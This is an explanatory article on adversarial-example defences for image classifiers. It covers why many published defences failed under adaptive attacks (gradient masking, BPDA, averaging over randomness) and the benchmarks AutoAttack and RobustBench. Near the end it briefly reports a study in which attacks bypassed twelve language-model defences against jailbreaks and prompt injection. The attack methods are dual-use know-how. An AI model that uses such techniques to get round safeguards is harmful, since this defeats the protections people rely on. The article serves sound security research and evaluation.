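The hardest method to defeat ran each picture through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and flagged the picture if the answers disagreed. The merged attack failed because the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, these changes were about five times as large as those needed on an undefended network, but still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner called the defence the only one that was "not completely broken".

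The failed attempt is as informative as the successful one, because an inventor who stopped there would have run an honest adaptive test and found a 60 per cent detection rate for a defence that did not work. Seven of the ten methods had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Strictly speaking, their results apply only to the rebuilt versions.

### Hidden gradients

Akhtar and Mian noted that distillation could be seen as gradient masking, though they described distillation separately because it was so popular.

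Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, all with the value 0.54. The classifier labels a picture "cat" if its average pixel value is below 0.55 and "dog" otherwise, so raising every pixel by 0.02 changes the label to "dog". The defender then adds a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The original picture's pixels all become 0.5, and its label is still "cat".

To find the gradient, the attacker calculates how the classifier's output changes when a pixel rises very slightly, say from 0.54 to 0.541. The rounded value stays at 0.5, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero for every pixel. The fast gradient sign method therefore leaves the picture unchanged. But raising every pixel to 0.56 still fools the classifier, because each pixel then rounds to 0.6 and the classifier outputs "dog". The same small change also works without the defence, so the defence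 has only made it harder to find.

The attacker can get round this by keeping the rounding when running the classifier but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier's score, the approximation is:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f(v) at v = g(x)

The method works because g(x) is close to x. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general form of it called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The researchers who later attacked printed pictures used the same idea, treating printing and photographing as if they left the image unchanged. Ignoring the defensive step altogether is much less effective, and against one defence it didn't work at all.

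Athalye and colleagues describe three ways to hide a gradient, of which rounding is one. Another is to add randomness, so that a gradient computed from one random draw is misleading. The attacker can average over many draws, as in the attack that made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle from most angles. The third is to run a very long computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The attacker can replace that computation with a simpler approximation or rewrite the problem to avoid it.

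### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then tested every defence accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. There were nine. They judged that seven relied on hidden gradients, and broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of them show the size of the drop:

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
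|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | For example, rebuilds the picture from pieces of clean ones | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar but more typical one | 46% | 9% |

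Thermometer encoding is a real version of the rounding example. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and a small change to the pixel usually alters none of them. The original paper's results already gave reason for doubt, because examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80. The encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50 per cent accuracy. The network with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

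"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed randomly resizing images as a defence and dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over those choices, and their altered images worked even when success required fooling the classifier in ten out of ten trials.

Defense-GAN, which tries to replace each digit with the closest one an image generator can produce, was only partly broken. The attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time. The two defences that were not broken were both forms of adversarial training.

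The count of seven includes a statistical measure for recognising adversarial examples, whose inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. Later accounts tend to overstate the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that all seven were broken, without mentioning that one break was partial, and in 2025 Carlini and colleagues gave the number of broken defences as eight.

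Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

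The list of five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients came with a warning that it might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise to the network and reported that other researchers had used the list as a complete test anyway. A defence can show none of the five signs and still be hiding its gradients.

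### The 2019 guidelines

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a long checklist. Its main requirement is that researchers try as hard as they can to break their own defence once they have finished it. They should attack the whole system, choose a loss function that suits the defence, and work out why existing attacks fail.

The guide turns several of the five warning signs into routine tests and adds others. Researchers should double the number of attack steps and check that the success rate has stopped rising. They should try at least one attack that uses only the model's final label, and one that uses a substitute model as similar as possible to the defended one. If a defence combines several methods, they should remove parts of it and attack what remains. They should first try any new attack of their own on a defence that others have already broken, because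 an attack that fails there is probably faulty.

One item in the guide is to report the worst result on each image across all the attacks tried. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the test images, but different halves. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, but an attacker who tries both on every image reduces it to zero.

The guide also recommends that researchers who propose a defence release their code and trained models, so that others can test it without rebuilding it. The team that tested the ICLR defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating their security.

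Carlini and colleagues also responded to a misuse of the 2017 study of detectors, which some researchers had cited to justify testing only against an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. They regretted not making clear that the study had included this attacker only to show how weak some detectors were.

The guide's checklist begins with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. According to the guide, a useless defence could pass every test, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all. The guide also predicts that different flaws would become common after 2019.

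### Thirteen more defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2021 survey of the vision literature covers only some of them. In a separate essay, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably", but found that defences were failing in the same way as before, often because they made the gradient hard to follow.

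Testing had improved in one respect. Many earlier papers had only shown that existing attacks failed, but ten of the thirteen included an adaptive attack. (The joint paper's abstract suggests that all thirteen did.) The inventors had taken up the proactive approach, but their attacks were too weak. Many knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their results had another cause, but Carlini says they were wrong every time.

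The failure of the thirteen defences shows that knowing about a mistake is not enough to avoid it, but it is not a fair test of the 2019 guide, because some of the papers came out before it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and that researchers have to design and tune an adaptive attack by hand for each defence. Their paper therefore describes how they found each attack, whereas earlier papers had mostly reported the result.

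This also explains why a checklist has limited value. It can include an instruction to attack the defence properly, but the attack depends on the details of that defence, and the inventor may have little practice at attacking anything. Carlini did not claim to know whether defences were improving, but he thought there was a good case that evaluations were.

### The case of Sabre

Sabre is a more recent defence, which filters the input to remove the adversarial change. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of gradient masking in the published results and traced them to an error in the evaluation code. Sabre's inventors then changed the defence three times, and he broke each new version:

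| Version | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Corrected one line | 0% robust accuracy |
| First revision, with a new component | Corrected one more line | Below the baseline |
| Second revision | Left out one line during the attack | 0% robust accuracy |
| Third revision, with more new components | Added a minus sign to one attack setting | Broken |

Sabre's case shows the whole sequence on a small scale. Each revision addressed the last attack, and a small adjustment to the attack defeated the revision. Athalye and colleagues had written in 2018 that anyone who changes a defence after testing it needs a new adaptive attack for the new version. The table relies on the attacker's own account, but other researchers can easily check changes this small.

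The episode also shows that an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea behind a defence. A bug that stops an attack from working produces the same high accuracy as real robustness, and an inventor has less reason to look for bugs when the accuracy is excellent than when it is disappointing.

### Can language models do the breaking?

Defences would be easier to check if a program could attack them. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues released in 2025, measures how well language models can do this. The team started with 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defences, chose 211 varied ones with public code, and got the code from 46 of them to run. Some papers had several defences or implementations, so this gave 51 targets. For each target, the language model had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeded if the defence's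 accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

Agents designed for general programming broke none of the 51. The researchers then built an agent for this task, which worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for these targets, the number of defences that survived each stage of the agent's work fell steadily:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
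| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 of 51 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore broke about a fifth of the defences. Much of the difficulty lay in the software. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that it didn't have. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 6 or 9 of the 51 real ones. (The paper gives both figures.)

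These results measure the models and reveal little about the defences. The 40 defences the agent did not beat may be just as weak as the 11 it did, because it often failed before attacking anything. A success does not always count as a break of the original defence either, because the researchers may have run a simplified version or used poor settings. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do. If a later model solved most of the benchmark, that would cast doubt on Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

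Researchers are still breaking new defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported bypassing twelve recent defences meant to stop jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Defences for image classifiers have a different task, but re-evaluations of them have found similar gaps.

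### Do the breaks overstate the problem?

One objection to this history is that attackers choose their targets. If they pick defences that look easy to break, a record of 13 out of 13 is weak evidence about the average defence. Carlini says he and his colleagues chose thirteen that "looked interesting", which is not a random sample. Researchers also seldom get credit for breaking a single defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, published attacks tend to concentrate on flaws that many defences share, so researchers may overlook a defence with an unusual design, whether or not it works.

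The studies differ in how open they are to this objection:

| Study | How the researchers chose targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors, 2017 | The first seven papers on detection | All 10 defeated, one with difficulty |
| ICLR defences, 2018 | All that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 6 of 9 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Three conferences, 2020 | Defences that looked interesting | 13 of 13 broken |
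| Sabre, 2024 | A single defence | All four versions broken |

The 2018 study is the best guide to how often defences fail, because it covered every defence that met a fixed rule. Seven out of nine is still a high proportion, but nine is a small number. Even if the nine were a random sample of similar defences, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 94 per cent. They also came from one conference in one year, when gradient masking was less well known.

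Carlini took part in all four studies, but their results mostly don't depend on his opinion, because anyone can run the altered images through the defended classifier and count the errors. His choice of targets could still have affected the overall picture, though other people have found the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Croce and others, a team that didn't include him, which broke nine defences.

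The published record is too incomplete to give a failure rate for the whole literature. The 2019 guide says that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be wrong. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues could cite more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, but their own search had found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. Even if only a few hundred of those papers do, most of their defences have no published break. Many are minor variations on adversarial training and may be about as robust as the original. Many others would be hard to test because their authors released no code or the code no longer runs.

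The evidence therefore supports the claim that most defences experts have attacked have failed, and it is a reasonable guess that most defences in general fail. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a new defence. One working attack refutes a claim of robustness, while a defence that nobody has seriously attacked has only its inventors' own test in its favour. The 2020 study found that such tests had been wrong in all thirteen cases.

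## Which defences have held up?

Two kinds of defence, adversarial training and certified defences, have survived serious attempts to break them. Adversarial training makes a network more robust but offers no proof of robustness, and most of its measured gains have held up against stronger attacks. Certified defences come with a proof, but the proof usually covers only very small changes to the input. On anything harder than handwritten digits, neither has brought a classifier's accuracy under attack close to its accuracy on unaltered images.

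### Adversarial training

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

min over θ of  E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to image x, J for the loss and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

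Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer alternates between rough solutions:

1. Take a batch of training images and run projected gradient descent (PGD) on each one, against the network as it currently stands. For CIFAR-10, the team used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 255-step scale.
2. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
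3. Attack the next batch afresh, because the network has changed.

Danskin's theorem justifies the second step. For a smooth enough function, the gradient at the worst-case input can also be used to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training requires a large enough network and a strong attack to generate the training examples. A network trained with the fast gradient sign method and a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow set of changes that method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

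Adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of the team's larger CIFAR-10 network from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The network's accuracy under attack was as low as 45.8 per cent. The team called this robustness "still far from satisfactory", but also wrote that secure neural networks were within reach.

### AutoAttack

For the next three years, most papers on defences chose their own attacks and settings, so their scores were hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

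- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and restarts from the best point found so far.
- The same method aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with a new loss function.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The new loss deals with the trick that had made defensive distillation look strong. In its basic form, it is

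loss = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defender can't stop the attack by inflating the logits.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the original result, which came from running PGD with 180 restarts. All nine randomised models they tested also scored lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

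The median drop among the 49 was only about 4 points, so most claims were somewhat optimistic, but a sizeable minority were badly wrong. These large errors had distorted the ranking. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Zhang and Xu claimed the highest accuracy, 68.7 per cent, and Wang and Zhang the second highest, 66.9 per cent. AutoAttack reduced these to 36.5 and 26.9 per cent, well below its result of 44.0 per cent for Mądry's much older network. (Croce and Hein list the earlier figure for that network as 47.0 per cent, although the 2017 paper has 45.8.) A model by Carmon and colleagues, which used adversarial training with extra data, ranked first after falling from 62.5 to 59.5 per cent.

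Several research teams did not reply or could not supply a model, so the 49 are not a random sample. Croce and Hein also presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings and varied attacks.

### RobustBench

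*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricts which defences can enter its public leaderboard, because a fixed test is fair only if it works about equally well on every model. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, and it may not use randomness when it classifies or run an optimisation for each input. These rules closely match the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to submit the trained model, which the organisers test themselves.

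The rules exclude many defences that only look strong, but they would also exclude a good one with an unusual design. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, because they consider reliable scores more important than including every kind of defence.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible model. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5 per cent. Square Attack had been much more effective against it than the gradient attacks, a known sign of hidden gradients, so the organisers ran Square Attack with 30 random starts, which reduced robust accuracy to 7.4 per cent. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the other three attacks.

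The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which matters near the top. In early April 2026, MeanSparse was second on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. It adds an operation to the network in first place, and under AutoAttack it seemed to raise that network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent. An attack that approximated the gradient of the added operation erased the improvement, reducing accuracy to 73.1 per cent. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

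*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the images AutoAttack alters. This is weak evidence that an attacker with the same budget would fail, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detectors by attacking them directly.

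### The scores since 2017

AutoAttack also makes it possible to compare models from different years. The table gives four leading CIFAR-10 models, by Mądry, Carmon, Rebuffi and Bartoldson and their respective colleagues, all at 8/255:

| Year of paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43 |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30 |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 26 |
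| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20 |

The 2024 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first on RobustBench in early April 2026, with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy. The gap between clean and robust accuracy has more than halved since 2017, but gains in robust accuracy have slowed, from about 15 points in the first two years to 7 in the next two and 7 in the three after that.

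Scores are much lower on CIFAR-100. The leading model on RobustBench in April 2026, from a 2023 paper, had 42.7 per cent robust accuracy and 75.2 per cent clean accuracy.

### Certified defences

A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower limit. In Croce and Hein's test, the two limits nearly meet for one handwritten-digit network whose developers had trained it to be easy to certify. The developers had proved that it was at least 93.32 per cent accurate against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 per cent, which leaves only 64 images in 10,000 uncertain.

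Exact proofs take too much computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by adding noise to the input and treating the network as a black box. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, it works roughly as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and return the most common label.
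3. Use the share of votes to calculate p, a cautious lower limit on how often the network would choose that label over all possible noise.
4. If p is above one half, certify that no change with an L2 distance below R can alter the label.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into that number. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". Allowing for sampling error, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true share is at least 97.6 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, so R is 0.25 × 1.98, or about 0.49.

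The formula holds because moving the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The attacker does best if the boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and the picture moves straight towards it. The share of "cat" votes then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It is still about 84 per cent after a move of 0.25, but it reaches 50 per cent at 0.49, where another label could win.

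A radius of 0.49 is modest. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally, that radius covers a change of only about 2.3 of the 255 steps per value. Covering every change that RobustBench allows at 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. With σ at 0.25, the certified radius is only about 0.95 even when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Doubling the noise doubles that figure, but the network then has to recognise pictures under very heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy. Each classification also requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times.

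In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes smoothed models because they use randomness. It also omits certified accuracy, because Croce and colleagues found that this lower bound often greatly understates a model's robustness, especially if the model's training did not include certification. The leaderboard alone is therefore not enough for choosing a model with guaranteed robustness.

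### What robustness costs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each weight update needs a new attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model also used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

The loss of clean accuracy affects users even when nobody attacks. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, Mądry's adversarially trained network has better overall accuracy only when more than about 15 per cent of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 model, compared with an ordinary classifier that is almost always right on clean images, the threshold is about 8 per cent. Few systems face that many attacks, so the case for adversarial training usually depends on errors under attack being much more harmful than ordinary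 ones.

Average scores also hide differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely by class, and that models trained for L-infinity robustness did particularly badly on the deer class. Most of these models were also underconfident. Their predicted probabilities differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary model, although simple rescaling removed much of this gap.

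Protection can end abruptly outside the budget used in training. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. The network kept good accuracy under fairly large L2 changes, which were not used in its training, but the team tested this only with PGD. Such training does not cover completely different changes, such as the voice conversion used against speech recognisers.

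### Does scale close the gap?

More computation and more data have both raised the scores, so perhaps enough of them would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this idea by training networks of 6 to 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including this one:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are fitted constants, and B and E depend on the quality of the images. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms but don't reduce E.

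The formulas were a good guide to training. They indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same computation, beat it by about 1 point. Part of the recent progress therefore came from using computation more efficiently.

The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited perfect training images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024, whereas the record model used a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extends a trend almost a billionfold, so it can't be precise, but it suggests that the 2024 methods won't succeed through more computing power alone.

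Bartoldson's team also asked why accuracy should level off below 100 per cent. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the object in its label, and in some cases convincingly showed something else.

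RobustBench limits the size of perturbations so that they are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. If the study is right, attacks on a very robust model do change the correct label for about 7 per cent of the test images, and no classifier should be expected to give those images their original labels. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

The study's estimate of average human accuracy is 90.5 per cent, close to the limit in the forecast. That agreement is suggestive, but the human estimate is weak because it comes from three people who all worked on the project and assumes that they would have classified the other 7,371 images perfectly. The attack was also aimed at the network, so people might do worse on images designed to fool humans.

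### Steady progress or slow progress?

The case for steady progress is that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44 to 74 per cent under the same test, while clean accuracy has also improved. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the better adversarially trained models by only a few percentage points, so these gains are much more reliable than the claims that failed. Researchers have also built on one another's work. The best entries when RobustBench began were variants of Mądry's method, with additions such as extra data and averaged weights, and the 2024 record used the same basic approach.

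In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, describe resistance to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. The leaderboard supports their view that progress has been slow. If robust accuracy kept rising at its 2021–2024 rate of about 2.4 points a year, it would reach 90 per cent only around 2031, and the record did not improve in the two years to April 2026.

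Rando and colleagues nevertheless defend work on the toy problem. It has a fixed budget, a clear test of success and strong automatic attacks, so researchers can tell whether a new method is better than an old one. Jailbreaks have none of these, which makes a defence's success against them harder to measure. Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers have moved on from an artificial exercise to real security problems, which may be a good reason to change subject.

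## Why are there more attack papers than defence papers?

Most counts find more papers on attacks than on defences, but the gap depends on the kind of conference, and machine-learning conferences often publish more papers on defences. Attacks being easier can't be the only reason for the gap, because attack papers should then outnumber defence papers at every kind of conference.

### Counting both sides

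Zhang (2026), who calls for better incentives for defence research, hand-sorted the papers cited in 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers on AI security and privacy. A paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defence if it was a way of preventing, detecting or certifying against one. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers in which neither attack nor defence dominated. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

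*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* counted papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading venues over three years. About 74 per cent of those at machine-learning venues dealt with defence, compared with 40 per cent at vision venues. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) counted papers on evasion at two security conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, and found 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers in 2023.

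| Papers counted | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Cited in 16 SoKs, all venues | 1.24 |
| Cited in the same SoKs, security venues | 2.10 |
| Cited in the same SoKs, AI venues | 1.12 |
| Leading vision venues, three years to about 2021 | About 1.5 |
| Leading machine-learning venues, same years | About 0.35 |
| Two security conferences, 2023, evasion only | 5.25 |

The figures of 1.5 and 0.35 assume that every paper not about defence was about attack. The 2021 survey also reports that the two groups of venues published at almost the same rate, so defence papers were the majority of its sample, at roughly 57 per cent.

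Zhang also found a higher ratio of attack papers to defence papers at vision conferences than at machine learning conferences. The ratio was 0.82 at NeurIPS and 0.84 at ICML, but 4.64 at the vision conference CVPR. Two other vision conferences, ICCV and ECCV, had ratios of exactly 10 and 17, which may each be based on a single defence paper.

### How much the choice of surveys matters

Zhang's overall ratio depends heavily on two SoKs. One, by Suya and colleagues, concerns black-box attacks and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other concerns certified robustness and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Adding up Zhang's figures before the removal of duplicates shows what happens without them:

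| SoKs included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Leaving out one SoK can almost close the gap or make it much wider, but most SoKs cite more attacks than defences. The table in Zhang's paper shows this for 12 of the 16 (the text gives 11), and the median ratio of attacks to defences is 1.8.

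The average of 2.15 for the other surveys is less informative, because averaging ratios exaggerates the side in the numerator, which here is attacks. If one survey cites two attacks per defence and another of the same size cites two defences per attack, together they cite equal numbers of each, but their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also lists a survey with 14 attacks and 68 defences but gives no ratio for it. Including it would lower the figure to 1.45.

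These numbers cover all of AI security, including attacks that steal models or reveal training data. Five of Zhang's surveys concern adversarial examples, and four of those are about physical attacks. The fifth, a 2020 survey of object recognition by Serban, Poll and Visser, includes 27 attack papers and 45 defence papers. The evidence for an imbalance is therefore fairly good for security conferences but weak for research on adversarial examples as a whole.

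### One success against every possible attack

Attack papers make claims that are easier to prove. An attack paper can succeed by showing inputs that fool a model, while a defence paper claims that an attacker can't find any, at least within some limit. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) notes that a defended model must give good outputs for every possible input, whereas most models work well on only a tiny share of them. It adds that researchers lack the theory to describe what an attacker's search will find, which makes it hard to prove that a defence rules out any adversarial inputs.

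Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made this precise for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that turn negative numbers into zero. They compared the difficulty of two questions about an input x:

Attack: is there an x′ within ε of x with f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

Defence: are there permitted weights θ such that every x′ within ε of x gets the same label as x?

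The attacker's problem is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but has no known fast way of finding one in every case. The defender's problem is in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is harder still. Even someone who guesses the right weights must check them against every perturbed input x′. This difficulty arises even when defending a single original input, and a useful defence has to protect many.

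The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses networks that imitate logical formulas, which training might never produce. In practice, attackers often fool an ordinary image classifier in a few gradient steps, even though their problem is also NP-complete. The theorem also covers only defences built in during training. Marro and Lombardi's defence, Counter-Attack, instead attacks each input to check whether a small change would alter the label. If it uses an exact attack, running the defence is NP-hard, but fooling it with a change larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so the attacker has the harder problem.

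Cryptography is another reason for caution. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that the defender seems to have the advantage there, even though a cipher also has to withstand every attack.

The difficulty of defending is also a poor guide to the number of papers, since a paper still counts if its defence later fails. Plenty of people were evidently willing to try, since Carlini wrote in 2020 that researchers had submitted between 50 and 100 defences to each of the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences.

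Zhang suggests some more practical reasons for the imbalance. Every new model gives attackers something new to test, and they can choose favourable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's gradients often work best when the model processes one example at a time. Defenders have to handle less convenient cases and keep the model useful. Companies may also keep their defences secret, in which case the published record contains fewer defences than people use.

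### What authors and reviewers reward

Carlini thinks authors have little reason to test their own defences properly. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. He doesn't accuse anyone of running a bad test on purpose, but a good test takes time and can only make the paper harder to publish.

He also says there are too few qualified reviewers. Suppose each paper has three reviewers, and half of the available reviewers can recognise a weak test. One paper in eight, or about nine out of 75 defences, will then have no reviewer who can.

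Both problems help explain why so many published defences fail, but they don't explain a shortage of defence papers. If anything, they should increase the number, because they let weak defences get published. This still seemed to be happening in 2024, when Carlini complained in *yet another broken defense* that a top conference had accepted a paper with impossible claims, as it had the year before.

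Eykholt and colleagues describe the opposite problem, arguing that repeated failures have made reviewers so suspicious that a new defence must be almost perfect. Reviewers suspect, even without evidence, that the authors haven't tested it enough, and the authors have no time to run more experiments before the decision. Eykholt and colleagues cite two papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one conceded that its defence was harder to attack but called it "merely a clever version of gradient masking". A reviewer of the other asked for an adaptive attack. The authors replied that they had already tried one and asked how to improve it, but got no answer.

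These are reasonable complaints about the reviews, but they don't show that ICLR rejected sound defences. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defence worked. Tramèr, Carlini and others broke all thirteen defences they examined that year, so reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. ICLR also seems an unlikely source of the imbalance, since Zhang's sample includes slightly more defences than attacks from that conference.

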